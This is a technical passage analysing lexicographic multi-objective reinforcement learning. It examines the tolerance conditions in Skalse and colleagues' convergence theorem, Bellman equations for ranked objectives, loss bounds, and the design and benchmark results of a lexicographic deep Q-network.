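Suppose Expected SARSA starts with zeros in its table. As long as both actions pass the filter, the agent picks each half the time, and the entry for a tends to the solution of

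Q(a) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × Q(a) + 0.5 × 5)

which is about 5.91. Since 5.91 and 5 are within 2 of each other, both actions continue to pass. The agent stays there, with an expected reward of about 5.45 instead of 10. A second objective that strongly favours b makes things worse, because the agent then takes b every time and gets 5. Lexicographic Q-learning has no such trouble, because its target for the first objective uses the full maximum, so the entry for a rises to 10 and b fails the filter.

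In the one-objective example, any tolerance below about 0.91 avoids the trap, so Expected SARSA needs a smaller tolerance than the theorem states. Tercan and Prabhu had a related problem with a SARSA version of thresholded Q-learning, whose policy kept oscillating. They point out that the standard convergence result for SARSA requires the agent to become greedy, but an agent that accepts lower-valued actions does not become greedy.

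### The upper limit on the tolerance and tied actions

Read literally, the fifth condition requires a positive τ below the smallest difference between any two actions' values. If two actions have equal values in any state, that difference is zero and no tolerance qualifies. In the three-action state, A and B are equally safe, so the theorem would not apply.

But lower objectives matter only when actions tie on the higher ones. If no two actions ever tied on safety, each state would have one safest action, and an agent that learned only safety would already behave optimally. Read literally, the theorem therefore covers only tasks that do not need a lexicographic method.

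The literal reading also makes the theorem's third and fifth conditions incompatible when a task has at least two actions and relies on terminal states instead of discounting. Skalse and colleagues define a terminal state as one where every action gives zero reward and leaves the agent in that state, so all actions there have the same value.

The proof uses the fifth condition only to show that the filter eventually matches the exact set of tied actions. This requires τ to be above zero, so that tied actions pass despite small errors, and below the smallest nonzero difference, so that worse actions fail. Replacing "smallest difference" with "smallest nonzero difference" therefore repairs the condition by weakening it to what the proof requires. Skalse and colleagues do not write "nonzero", so this is an interpretation, though it is hard to see what else they could have meant.

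Even the repaired condition is stricter than lexicographic Q-learning requires, because the filter compares actions only with the best one. Suppose the three-action state had a fourth action with a safety of −0.31. The smallest nonzero difference would fall to 0.01, between the fourth action and C. A tolerance of 0.05 would still work, because both actions are at least 0.20 below the best. The relevant distance for each objective is from the best admissible action to the next one that does not tie with it.

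If all objectives share one tolerance, the smallest of these distances limits it. In the three-action state, the smallest distance is 0.20 for safety and 3 for speed, so a tolerance small enough for safety may be too small to absorb the noise in the speed estimates. The separate tolerances in the supplement avoid this problem.

The lower limit on the tolerance also matters. With a tolerance of zero, the filter usually keeps only one of A and B, because their noisy estimates approach −0.10 but are rarely equal. If it keeps each one half the time, the speed target for the state before the choice alternates between 1.8 and 4.5, averaging 3.15 instead of the correct 4.5. Skalse and colleagues describe the 1998 method of Gabor and colleagues as their own algorithm with a tolerance of zero, but this description omits the clipping in the 1998 method.

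Within these limits, the tolerance only stops estimation errors from breaking ties. Every action that passes the filter in the end is exactly as safe as the best, so the final policy gives up no safety for speed. Wray and colleagues instead use the tolerance to allow real concessions, such as a slightly longer trip with more self-driving. Skalse and colleagues call their condition on the tolerance "quite strong", because a designer generally cannot know the upper limit before the agent has learned the values.

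### Whether the Bellman equation holds

Two other papers seem to contradict the theorem. Q-learning uses the Bellman optimality equation, in which the value of a state under an optimal policy equals the highest Q-value among its actions. Tercan and Prabhu write that this equation does not hold for ranked objectives, as do Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*. If they are right, it is not obvious how a version of Q-learning can converge.

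The answer depends on which actions the maximum covers and on what counts as a tie.

| What counts as equal | Maximum over all actions | Maximum over admissible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ties | Fails below the first objective | Holds |
| Values within a tolerance below the action gap | Fails below the first objective | Holds, with the same sets as for exact ties |
| Values within a larger tolerance | Can fail for every objective | Has a solution, but the agent may earn less |
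| All values above a fixed threshold | Can fail for every objective | Gives only a lower bound on clipped values |

Xue and colleagues show that taking the maximum over all actions can give the wrong value for a lower objective. In their example, one action has values of 2 and 3 for the two objectives, and another has 1 and 4. The first action is lexicographically optimal, so the state's value for the second objective is 3, but the maximum over both actions is 4. The restricted maximum gives the correct value of 3 because the first objective admits only the first action. Their result is therefore compatible with the convergence theorem, whose update never uses the full maximum for a lower objective.

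They conclude that an agent cannot simply choose the action with the highest Q-value. That is true for each lower objective on its own, but when the Q-values are known, choosing by the whole ranked list of objectives is optimal. They then address how an agent can act well while its estimates are still uncertain.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the restricted equation holds for exact ties. By the standard theorem for a single reward, a policy is optimal for the first objective from every state exactly when it always picks actions with the highest Q₁. Removing all other actions leaves a smaller decision process in which every policy is optimal for the first objective. The second objective is then a single reward in that smaller process, so the standard theorem applies again, and the same step is repeated for each remaining objective. Skalse and colleagues use the same argument, but with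 learned tables instead of known values.

The proof of Shakerinava and colleagues also covers tasks in which future value on the first objective adds to the second. Because every policy in the smaller process has the same value for the first objective, the extra term does not tie the two objectives together. It is a fixed number for each state and action, and they treat it as part of the reward.

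A tolerance below the action gap gives the same sets of actions once the estimates are accurate, so the same equation holds. With a larger tolerance, the policies in the smaller process no longer all have the same value for the first objective. The restricted equation still has a solution, but it assumes that the agent takes the best admissible action from the next step on, and a lower objective may lead the agent to take a worse one. In Li's example, an agent can stay for a reward of −1 or leave for 0. The equation gives staying a value of −1, but an agent that stays forever receives −10.

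Tercan and Prabhu's claim concerns fixed thresholds. They compare policies by their clipped values, so two policies tie whenever both reach the threshold. Under this definition even the restricted equation fails, as in the corridor, where it gave values that were too low. Tercan and Prabhu treat the method of Skalse and colleagues separately, because its very small tolerances amount to a strict ranking. They object that it does not let a designer accept a loss on a higher objective, which limits its use but is not an error in its theory.

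A Bellman equation can also fail for reasons other than ranking. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, study objectives that count only the worst single cost on a route, for which the usual equation fails even with one objective. Suppose the next step costs 3, and the worst cost after it is either 0 or 6 with equal chance. The expected worst cost is the average of 3 and 6, or 4.5. An equation that uses only the average of the later costs, which is 3, gives 3. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the worst cost so far to the state, which makes a Bellman equation hold again and lets them plan for ranked objectives.

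Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, prove a Bellman equation for the set of all value functions that randomised policies can produce, without using any ranking rule. They also show that if one picks an achievable list of costs separately for each starting state, there may be no single policy that achieves them all. A lexicographic ranking with exact ties avoids this problem, because the theorem of Shakerinava and colleagues guarantees one policy that achieves the best list from every state.

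## What is guaranteed when the tolerance is too large or shrinks to zero

The convergence theorem assumes that the tolerance is smaller than the action gap, but a designer who does not know the gap may set the tolerance too high. Skalse and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result, Proposition 1, for any positive tolerance. It limits how much the agent can lose on the first two objectives but does not guarantee a lexicographically optimal policy.

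### How small losses add up

With a tolerance above the gap, the agent may take an action slightly worse than the best one at every step. A lemma bounds the total loss in value. If a policy π always picks an action whose true Q-value is at most δ below the best, its value from any state is at most δ/(1 − γ) below the optimum.

To prove it, let v*(s) be the best attainable value from state s, v^π(s) the value of following π, and q*(s, a) the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. If π picks a in state s, the shortfall there splits into two parts:

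v*(s) − v^π(s) = [ v*(s) − q*(s, a) ] + γ · E[ v*(s′) − v^π(s′) ]

The bracketed term is the loss from this one choice, which is at most δ. The rest is the discounted shortfall from the next state onward. Let L be the largest shortfall across all states. Then L ≤ δ + γL, so L ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

A process with a single state shows that this limit cannot be lowered. It has two actions, the first with a reward of 0 and the second with a reward of −δ, and both lead back to the same state. Taking the second action once and the first ever after gives a return of −δ, so the second action is exactly δ below the best. An agent that takes the second action every time receives −δ · (1 + γ + γ² + …), or −δ/(1 − γ). Skalse and colleagues also give a one-state example. Their proof of the lemma swaps the two policies and misprints a sum, but the result is correct.

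The total can therefore be 10 times the loss per step at a discount factor of 0.9, and 100 times at 0.99. Short episodes reduce this multiple. If every episode ends within H steps, the multiple is (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ), which is about 18 for 20 steps at a discount factor of 0.99.

### The limit for the first two objectives

Let π* be a lexicographically optimal policy and π_t the agent's policy at time t. Under the first four conditions of the convergence theorem, with discount factors below 1, Proposition 1 states that

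J₁(π*) − J₁(π_t) ≤ τ/(1 − γ) + a term that tends to zero

and that the same holds for J₂.

For the first objective, this follows almost directly from the lemma. Lexicographic Q-learning updates the first table with a maximum over all actions, so that table converges to the true values whatever the tolerance is. Any action that passes the first filter is therefore within τ of the best, plus an error that shrinks to zero. The later filters only remove actions, so the agent's final choice meets the same bound.

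The second objective needs one more step in the argument, because the first filter passes every action that truly ties for best, and possibly others. In the earlier three-action example, a tolerance of 0.25 admits C as well as A and B, which tie for safest. Extra actions cannot lower the best attainable value of the second objective, so the best policy over this larger set earns at least J₂(π*). The second filter keeps the agent within τ of that policy's value at each step, and the lemma then limits the total loss on this objective.

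Skalse and colleagues reverse the inclusion, putting the tolerant set inside the set of tied actions. This must be a slip, because the inclusion as printed is false for the three-action state and the proof depends on the opposite one. Once this is corrected, the proof works for lexicographic Q-learning, except in one unusual case.

When an action's value is exactly τ below the best, noise in the estimates determines whether the action passes the filter, and the outcome can keep changing forever. The second table averages over both outcomes, so the agent may head for a state because of a valuable action there, only for the filter to remove that action when the agent arrives. The loss on the second objective can then exceed the limit. Skalse and colleagues warn that the policy may oscillate when the tolerance is too large.

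The proposition limits losses but not gains. With a tolerance of 0.25 in the three-action state, the agent picks C, which loses 0.20 in safety and gains 4 units of speed compared with the lexicographically optimal choice.

### Why the third objective has no limit

Suppose action X has values of 1, 0.5 and 10 on three objectives, and action Y has values of 0.95, 1.0 and −100. Strict ranking picks X because it is better on the first objective. With a tolerance of 0.1, both actions pass the first filter, but the second filter removes X because its 0.5 is more than 0.1 below Y's 1.0. The agent then chooses Y and gets −100 on the third objective instead of 10.

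The agent would still choose Y if Y's third value were minus one million, because the first two filters ignore the third objective. No formula in τ and γ alone can therefore bound the loss. The proof for the second objective does not extend to the third because the actions that pass the first two filters may not include the lexicographically optimal one. In this example, the first filter kept Y, which raised the value X needed to pass the second.

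The problem is hard to predict because a larger tolerance does not always make things worse. Below 0.05, the first filter removes Y. From 0.5 upwards, both actions pass both filters, and the agent picks X based on the third objective. The agent picks Y only when the tolerance is between these values.

In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein describe the same interaction in planning problems with known transition probabilities. An SSP, or stochastic shortest path problem, asks for the lowest-cost way to a goal when moves have random outcomes. In their simulated car race, the three costs are time, changes of velocity and entering unsafe locations. They explain that more slack on the first cost can allow a lower second cost, which tightens the limit on that cost when the planner optimises the third.

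Li and Czarnecki state, without proof, a bound that covers every objective. In positive notation, a policy that obeys the filters is less than τ_i/(1 − γ) below the best value for objective i, from every state. "Less than" should be "at most", since the one-state example reaches the bound exactly. But they compare the policy with the best one that the higher filters have left, not with a lexicographically optimal one. For the third objective in the example, only Y is left, so the agent loses nothing by this measure even though it gets −100.

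For the first objective, the two comparisons are the same because no filter has removed anything yet. For the second, the best remaining policy is at least as good as a lexicographically optimal one, so Li and Czarnecki's limit implies the limit in Proposition 1 when the values are exact. Xue and colleagues bound the regret for every objective, but their bound depends on an additional parameter for the trade-off between conflicting objectives.

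### When the limit exceeds everything at stake

Under the earlier safety reward of −1 for a collision, every policy has a return of at least −1 if episodes end at the first collision. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, Proposition 1 limits the total loss to 1, a bound that every policy meets.

The loss can be serious even when it is not quite that large. Suppose a car can drive safely or follow another car too closely, which carries a 1% chance of a collision at each step. The Q-value of following too closely is −0.01, because it is calculated as if the car drives safely afterwards, so the action passes the filter. If following too closely saves time, the car will do it at every step, which gives it a 63% chance of crashing within 100 steps and an expected discounted loss of about 0.50.

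The first objective can also fail without any accident. Suppose an agent in a corridor can reach a goal with a reward of 1 on its tenth move, the discount factor is 0.95 and the tolerance is 0.05. Going straight to the goal is worth 0.95⁹, or 0.630, while waiting one step first is worth 0.599. Waiting lowers the value by about 0.03, which is less than the tolerance, so it passes the filter. If the second objective is to save energy and every move uses some, the agent waits. It then faces the same choice in the same state, so it waits again and never reaches the goal.

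The agent loses the full 0.630, which is within the limit of 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1. Starting closer to the goal does not help. When the goal is n moves away, waiting one step reduces the return by (1 − γ) · γ^(n−1). This loss is largest at the last move, where it is exactly 0.05, so waiting passes the filter everywhere if the values are exact. With noisy estimates, the last move is the unusual case in which the filter never settles. When the goal is 15 or more moves away, walking away from it also passes the filter.

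To rule out waiting in every state, the tolerance must be smaller than the value lost by waiting in the state furthest from the goal. For a distance of 100 moves, that loss is about 0.0003 at a discount factor of 0.95. It is largest at a discount factor of 0.99, but even then it is only about 0.0037. A tolerance this small leaves little room for errors in the estimates.

The entries in the first table assume the best later choices, as in Li's example of an agent that can stay or leave, so the entry for waiting stays at 0.599 while the agent's actual return is 0. The designer cannot see this failure in the table and has to run the policy and measure its rewards to find it.

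Whether the agent gets stuck also depends on the second objective. If the agent had no reason to save energy, it would choose at random between waiting and moving and eventually reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu call an objective "terminating" if it pushes the agent to end the episode. They argue that the method fails when the first objective rewards only reaching the goal and the second is not terminating. This would explain why Vamplew and colleagues did not see the problem in a treasure-hunting task, where the second objective was to finish quickly.

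In the corridor, the designer may have wanted the tolerance only to absorb noise. In Tercan and Prabhu's maze, the designer wants it to allow a real concession, a detour around a bad tile. In the earlier calculation for that maze, the detour required a tolerance of 0.171, which also let the agent bump into a wall next to the goal. The same conflict arises without discounting. With a reward of −1 per step, a detour of two extra steps lowers the return by 2, while waiting for one step lowers it by 1. Any uniform tolerance that permits the detour therefore also permits waiting at each step, indefinitely.

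Tercan and Prabhu claim this only for tolerances that are the same in every state. A tolerance of 0.18 at the start and 0.02 elsewhere would let the agent take the detour and then make it continue to the goal. But the designer would have to know where in the maze a larger tolerance is worthwhile, and with that knowledge could almost write the policy by hand.

### Why SARSA does not solve the problem

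SARSA seems like a natural solution because it estimates the value of the policy the agent actually follows. If the agent in the corridor keeps waiting, its SARSA estimate for waiting falls towards zero. Once that estimate is more than 0.05 below the value of moving, the filter removes waiting and the agent moves.

But the policy does not settle, because the value estimates it produces lead the agent to change it. Suppose the agent walks on normally from every state except the one ten moves from the goal. In that state, moving is worth 0.630, so the filter's cut-off is 0.580. If the agent usually moves there, waiting once is worth 0.599, which passes the filter, so the agent starts to wait. If it usually waits, the value of waiting falls below 0.580, so the agent starts to move.

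Skalse and colleagues also state Proposition 1 for SARSA and Expected SARSA. Their proof sketch relies on the tolerance not affecting the first table, which is true of Q-learning but not of SARSA. The limit still holds for the first objective if the tables converge. The value of the agent's action is then within τ of the best available under its own policy, so by a similar geometric series, the policy's value is within τ/(1 − γ) of the optimum.

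The limit for the second objective can fail, for example in a small task with a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1. At the start, the agent can stop and receive no reward on either objective, or continue and receive 0 on the first and 100 on the second. If it continues, it passes through two more states, and in each it can give up 0.08 on the first objective to gain 1 on the second.

Each of these trades passes the filter, so the agent learns to make both. The SARSA estimate for continuing, on the first objective, is then

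0.9 × (−0.08) + 0.81 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.137

Stopping is worth 0, so continuing falls outside the tolerance and the agent stops. It gets 0 on the second objective, while a lexicographically optimal policy continues, refuses both trades and gets 100. The limit in Proposition 1 is only 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Lexicographic Q-learning avoids this loss because continuing has a value of 0 in its first table. It continues, makes both trades and gets about 101.7 on the second objective, but loses 0.137 on the first.

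### Limiting the total loss instead

The lemma justifies the planning rule of Wray and colleagues, which starts from an acceptable total loss D and sets the tolerance to (1 − γ)D. Their proof expands the value of the policy step by step. Each step can add a loss of at most the tolerance, discounted by one more factor of γ, so the total loss is at most D. They describe this as a worst-case guarantee, because it allows for the agent choosing the worst permitted action in every state, and say that designers can relax it in practice.

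The rule is very strict when a policy needs only one concession. In the maze, a designer willing to lose 0.171 in total would accept the detour. But at a discount factor of 0.9, the rule sets the tolerance to 0.0171, and the first move of the detour falls short by ten times that amount, so the agent crosses the bad tile no matter how bad it is. To permit the detour, the designer would have to accept a loss of 1.71, which is more than the goal is worth.

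Tercan and Prabhu conclude that tolerances with this guarantee are generally too tight to express what users want. They report that Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein observed something similar in 2015 and argued that the method can still be useful with larger tolerances, though without the guarantee. Miura and colleagues credit the same 2015 work with showing that limits on single actions can produce policies arbitrarily worse than the best one within the total limit. The maze is a simple example, because the loss from crossing the tile grows with the tile's penalty.

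Pineda's team instead limited the total loss. Their planner first finds the lowest possible first cost from the starting state. It then minimises the second cost over all policies whose first cost exceeds that minimum by no more than the allowed loss, and handles the remaining costs in order in the same way. Each stage is a constrained decision process. In the corridor, a total limit of 0.05 would rule out waiting forever, which loses 0.630.

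Miura and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for tasks without discounting. Suppose that some policy is certain to reach the goal, and that any policy that might never reach it has an infinite first cost. Then, even with slack, an optimal policy exists that is certain to reach the goal, because a finite slack excludes any policy whose first cost is infinite. Wray's rule does not help in such tasks, since (1 − γ) · D is zero when the discount factor γ is 1.

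Using the full allowance under a total limit usually requires a randomised policy. In Miura and colleagues' example, one route has costs of 0 and 1 on the two objectives, and the other has costs of 1 and 0. With an allowance of 0.3 on the first objective, the best policy takes the second route 30% of the time, for an average cost of 0.7 on the second objective. A deterministic policy has to take the first route every time, for a cost of 1 on the second objective. Pineda's team showed that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

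To compare the two kinds of limit, Miura and colleagues ran planners on a car race, a search-and-rescue task and a route-planning task for hybrid vehicles. They used the same numbers for the allowed loss per action and the allowed total loss, so the total limit was stricter. In search and rescue, the per-action method's results jumped as the allowed loss grew, while the total limit gave a finer balance between time and fuel. On one race track, the per-action method gave up no time for the other objectives, but this made little difference to those objectives' values. On the other two tracks, both methods achieved similar values, and the per-action results fluctuated more.

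The worst cases for a per-action tolerance are severe, but these experiments do not suggest that they are typical. A learning agent also cannot simply switch to a total limit. Miura and colleagues' planners use known transition probabilities and optimise whole policies, while a lexicographic Q-learning agent compares actions in one state at a time.

### Letting the tolerance shrink

A tolerance that shrinks to zero during learning will eventually fall below any action gap, however small, so the designer seems not to need to know the gap. But shrinking the tolerance to zero also removes any intended concessions, which are the reason Wray and Zilberstein include slack in their planning model for partly observed states in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. This is not a drawback for a designer who wants a strict ranking.

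However, the tolerance must also stay larger than the errors in the estimates, or the filter will separate actions that truly tie. Suppose actions A and B each lead to a collision 10% of the time, and the agent estimates their safety by averaging n outcomes for each. The difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.42/√n, which is 0.0042 after 10,000 outcomes. A tolerance of 1/n has by then fallen to 0.0001, so both actions pass the filter only about 2% of the time. The agent usually takes whichever one seems safer, as it would under strict ranking.

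A tolerance of n^(−1/4) shrinks more slowly. After 10,000 outcomes it is 0.1, which is about 24 times the standard deviation and still below the gap of 0.20 to action C. As n grows, the tolerance tends to zero but becomes larger relative to the noise, so for these plain averages it meets every condition in the proof.

Q-learning estimates can converge much more slowly than plain averages because their targets contain other estimates. For example, a state that leads back to itself with no reward has a true value of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1/n, the n-th update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1/n, so about 24% of the initial error remains after a million updates. Two equally safe actions might lead to two such states, with initial estimates of 1 and 0. If training restarts often enough for the agent to keep visiting both, the estimated values of the two actions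 still differ by more than 0.2 after a million updates. By then, a tolerance of n^(−1/4) has fallen to about 0.03, and it keeps shrinking faster than the error. The filter therefore keeps removing the same action forever, even if that action is far better for the second objective.

No single schedule is therefore safe for every task and learning rate. Skalse and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that a decaying tolerance would work if its decay were tied to the convergence of the estimates. Such a rule needs a measure of the remaining error, and the size of recent updates is a poor one. In the state that leads back to itself, the millionth update changes the estimate by only about 0.00000002, even though the estimate is still off by 0.24. A confidence width would be a better measure because it bounds the error.

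## How a lexicographic deep Q-network is built and how it performs in benchmarks

A lexicographic DQN replaces the tables of lexicographic Q-learning with neural networks. Skalse and colleagues call their version LDQN. It uses the same filter and restricted maximum as their tabular agent, but it trains on stored transitions, and each update changes the estimates for many states at once.

### One training step

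After each action, the agent stores the transition in its replay buffer, with one reward for each of the m objectives. It then trains as follows.

1. Draw a batch of stored transitions (s, a, r₁, …, r_m, s′).
2. For each transition, compute the Q-values of all objectives in the next state s′ and apply the filters in order. This gives the sets A₀(s′), A₁(s′), …, A_(m−1)(s′), where A₀(s′) contains every action.
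3. For each objective i, form the target y_i = r_i + γ_i · max_a′ Q_i(s′, a′), where a′ ranges over A_(i−1)(s′). If the episode ended at s′, the target is just r_i.
4. Adjust the weights so that each Q_i(s, a) moves towards y_i.

Suppose the next state is the three-action state from earlier, both rewards are 0, the discount factor is 0.9 and the safety tolerance is 0.05. The networks currently give these estimates:

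| Action | Safety estimate | Speed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.12 | 2.3 |
| B | −0.09 | 4.8 |
| C | −0.28 | 9.1 |

The safety target uses all three actions and is 0.9 × (−0.09) = −0.081. The safety filter's cut-off is −0.14, so only A and B pass. The speed target uses only those two actions and is 0.9 × 4.8 = 4.32.

If the safety estimate for C rose by just 0.002, from −0.141 to −0.139, C would pass the filter, and LDQN's speed target would nearly double to 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19. In an ordinary DQN, changing one estimate in the next state by 0.002 changes the target by at most 0.0018. If the estimates are stored in tables, the jumps in LDQN's speed target stop once the entries have converged. A network's estimates for one state keep shifting while it trains on others, so the jumps can continue.

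The replay buffer is also why deep versions build on Q-learning rather than SARSA. Dornheim rejects SARSA because it needs the next action that the current policy would take, while the buffer holds actions from older policies. With the restricted maximum, the agent can instead recompute the admissible actions for an old transition from its current estimates.

### Choices left to the implementer

The description of LDQN does not specify whether the objectives share a network. With separate networks, the speed rewards cannot affect the safety estimates, just as in the tabular method. A shared network learns useful features of the state only once, but every speed update also changes weights that the safety estimates depend on. A lower-priority objective can therefore disturb a higher-priority one, even though the filters and targets pass information only from higher to lower priorities.

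The scale of the rewards makes this worse. Suppose the speed estimate is off by 3 and the safety estimate by 0.1. With a squared-error loss, the gradient is proportional to the error, so the speed error has 30 times as much influence on the shared weights. The Huber loss, which Dornheim uses, caps the influence of any error above 1 and reduces the ratio to 10. Rescaling the rewards would reduce it further.

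Another open choice is whether the filter in step 2 uses the current network or the frozen target network. Using the frozen network keeps the admissible sets fixed until the target network is next updated, which keeps the targets stable. But the agent acts on the current network, so it may choose from one set of actions and learn values for another. Using the current network makes the two sets agree, but the targets can then jump after any update to that network, which the target network was meant to prevent. In the example, suppose the current network estimates the safety of C at −0.16 and the frozen network estimates it at −0.11. With the other estimates unchanged, the speed target is 4.32 with the current filter and 8.19 with the frozen one.

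Anyone who wants to reproduce the results would have to look for these details in lmorl, the code repository that the paper links to.

### Tolerances in proportion to the best value

In their experiments, Skalse and colleagues use a proportional tolerance, a fraction of the best action's value, so multiplying all rewards by 100 does not change which actions the filter keeps.

A tolerance set as a fraction of the best Q-value fails when that value is negative. Suppose an objective counts penalties as negative rewards, the best action has a value of −10 and the fraction is 5%. The tolerance is then 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5, and the cut-off is −10 − (−0.5) = −9.5. Even the best action is below the cut-off, so no action passes. Using the absolute value of the best Q-value to calculate the tolerance fixes this by moving the cut-off to −10.5.

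Skalse and colleagues include the absolute value when they introduce the rule in their supplement, but omit it in their list of hyperparameters. The omission is probably a misprint, because without the absolute value, an agent that always ranked a negative-valued objective first would have no admissible action. A planner can avoid the problem by treating costs as positive numbers to minimise, as Zhang and colleagues do in their lexicographic planning algorithm. Their algorithm keeps every action whose expected cost is at most a fixed amount ε above the lowest.

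A proportional tolerance has a second fault, which the absolute value does not fix: it depends on where zero lies. In a task that never ends, adding 0.01 to the safety reward at every step does not change which policy is safest, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it adds 1 to every Q-value. The safety values of A, B and C in the three-action state change from −0.10, −0.10 and −0.30 to 0.90, 0.90 and 0.70. With a fraction of 50%, the tolerance rises from 0.05 to 0.45, so the filter now admits C, and the agent chooses it for its speed.

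With the usual safety reward of −1 for a collision, the tolerance also grows with the danger. If the tolerance is 50% of the safest action's value, an agent whose safest action has a value of −0.05 accepts actions with values as low as −0.075. In an emergency where the safest action has a value of −0.60, it accepts values as low as −0.90.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, the 2026 thesis by Benoît Alcaraz, suggests a different scale. Its rule sets the tolerance to a percentage of the range between the best and worst actions still available:

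cut-off = max Q − (ρ/100) · (max Q − min Q)

Neither the sign of the values nor an added constant affects this filter. (The thesis gives an example with violation values of 0, −1 and −0.2 and a ρ of 10, for which the cut-off should be −0.1. It prints 0.1, which even the best action fails to reach.)

Setting the tolerance as a percentage of the range also causes problems. At 25%, the tolerance in the three-action state is 0.05, and C fails. Adding a fourth action that is certain to cause a collision, with a value of −1, would raise the tolerance to 0.225 and let C pass. The agent would then accept more risk because a much worse option existed. For any percentage below 100, the action with the lowest estimate fails unless all the estimates are exactly equal. In a state with two equally safe actions, noise in the estimates therefore determines which one the agent may take, even though a tolerance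 is partly meant to prevent this.

A fixed tolerance for each objective avoids all these faults, but the designer has to know the scale of the values. This is fairly easy for a safety objective that counts collisions, because a value of −0.10 means roughly a 10% chance of a collision.

### Tests in GridNav, CartSafe and Intersection

Skalse and colleagues tested LDQN in three simulated environments, with safety ranked above the task reward. In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and must keep the cart within a safe region. In GridNav, it crosses a large grid to a goal while avoiding unsafe squares, and random disturbances sometimes push it off course. In Intersection, it drives a car through an intersection with other traffic.

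Each method ran ten times in each environment. The three baselines come from constrained reinforcement learning, in which the designer sets a limit on cost instead of ranking the objectives.

- RCPO subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and adjusts the weight of the penalty during training.
- AproPO looks for a policy whose average reward and cost fall within a region that the designer has specified.
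- VaR_AC limits the probability that the total cost of an episode exceeds a given level.

Differences in results between LDQN and these methods partly reflect their different objectives. A constrained agent gains nothing by reducing cost further once it is within the limit, while a lexicographic agent gives up any amount of reward to reduce cost by more than its tolerance. Lower cost and lower reward for LDQN would therefore not show that it learns better or worse than these methods.

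In GridNav, LDQN was the safest method but earned no reward. This result has at least two possible explanations, which have opposite implications for the method.

One possible explanation is that LDQN did what a strict ranking requires. Suppose the route to the goal passes five squares where a disturbance has a 2% chance of pushing the agent onto an unsafe square. The expected cost of the trip is about 0.1, while an agent that stays in a safe corner has a cost of 0. Unless the tolerance permits the trip, the ranking requires the agent to stay in the corner. The fault would then lie with the ranking, since the designer of a delivery robot would not want it to stay there.

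The other explanation is that the proportional tolerance was too small. Far from any unsafe square, all actions are almost equally safe, with values close to zero. If the best value is −0.001 and the fraction is 5%, the tolerance is 0.00005. A neural network's errors are surely larger than that, so the safety filter would usually leave a single action, determined by noise. The goal network would then have no influence, and the agent would wander through the safe part of the grid.

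GridNav has finitely many states, so a planner that knows the transition probabilities could compute the lexicographically optimal policy. If that policy also earns no reward, the first explanation is right. Counting how many actions pass the safety filter in each state would test the second. Tercan and Prabhu list failure to reach the goal among the practical problems of earlier lexicographic methods, but their maze example fails for a different reason. In that example, the goal is the first objective and the tolerance is too large.

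### Whether failure in Intersection was graceful

In Intersection, every method collided about as often as an agent that acts at random. Skalse and colleagues regard the way their agents fail as graceful, and there is a good argument for this view. If no available policy is safer than another, a lexicographic agent should go on to the next objective, since it gains nothing by refusing to drive.

But an agent can only observe its estimates, and these can also be close together because the safety network hasn't learned to distinguish between actions. Suppose 30% of random drives end in a collision and the safety network has learned only this average, so it gives every action in every state a value of −0.30. All actions then pass the filter, and LDQN behaves exactly like a DQN trained on the task reward alone, even though its design ranks safety first. The agent can therefore cause a collision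 that it would have avoided if it had known how.

If the traffic makes collisions unavoidable, the designer needs a different task, or a car that stays out of the intersection. If the network has failed to learn, the designer needs more training, better inputs or a larger network. A simple hand-written driver that waits for a gap in the traffic would help to distinguish these two cases. If it collides much less often than the random agent, safer driving was possible and the agents failed to learn it.

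The baselines had the same collision problem, so the ranking probably did not cause it. But the result is no evidence that ranking safety first makes a deep agent safer in traffic. A cautious design would treat an uninformative safety estimate as a reason to stop, for example by handing over to a fallback controller when the best safety value is below a fixed level. A tolerance cannot do this, because it is only used to compare actions with one another.

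Ten runs per method is also a small sample for a claim about safety. If each run had a 10% chance of producing a dangerous policy, there would be a 35% chance that none of the ten did.

### Varying the tolerance

A designer who does not know the action gap can train the agent with several tolerances and compare the results. Skalse and colleagues did this with tolerances from 0 to 1. At 0, the agent follows a strict ranking.

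If the tolerance is a fraction, the effect of the upper end of the range depends on the sign of the values. For an objective with positive values, a fraction of 1 puts the cut-off at zero, so every action with a non-negative value passes. For an objective that counts costs, the same fraction only allows the cost to double. In the three-action state, the cut-off would be −0.20, so C, at −0.30, would still fail and would need a fraction of 2 to pass. The same sweep can therefore go from strict ranking to almost no ranking for one objective but allow only modest concessions for another.

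Sweeping the tolerance also shows only its combined effect on noise and concessions. If reward rises as the tolerance grows, the agent may have stopped breaking ties at random or started to accept real risk. The measured cost helps distinguish the two, because breaking true ties differently doesn't change it.

### Conditions of the theorem that the experiments break

The convergence theorem covers only finite tables, so it does not apply to LDQN. The tabular experiments of Skalse and colleagues do not meet its conditions either, because their agents used constant exploration and learning rates, while the theorem requires exploration to approach zero and the learning rates to shrink.

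Constant exploration is the less serious departure because it does not change the values that Q-learning learns. It does affect behaviour, since an agent that explores 5% of the time takes about five unfiltered actions in a 100-step episode. Measuring the learned policy therefore requires switching exploration off.

A constant learning rate affects the filter. Suppose actions A and B each lead to a collision 10% of the time, so that a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.3. With a constant learning rate α, the table entry keeps fluctuating around the true value with a standard deviation of

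0.3 × √(α/(2 − α))

which is about 0.07 for a rate of 0.1. The difference between the two entries has a standard deviation of about 0.10. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore keeps both actions only about 40% of the time, however long the agent trains. The designer can reduce the learning rate or raise the tolerance, but the gap of 0.20 to action C limits how far the tolerance can rise.

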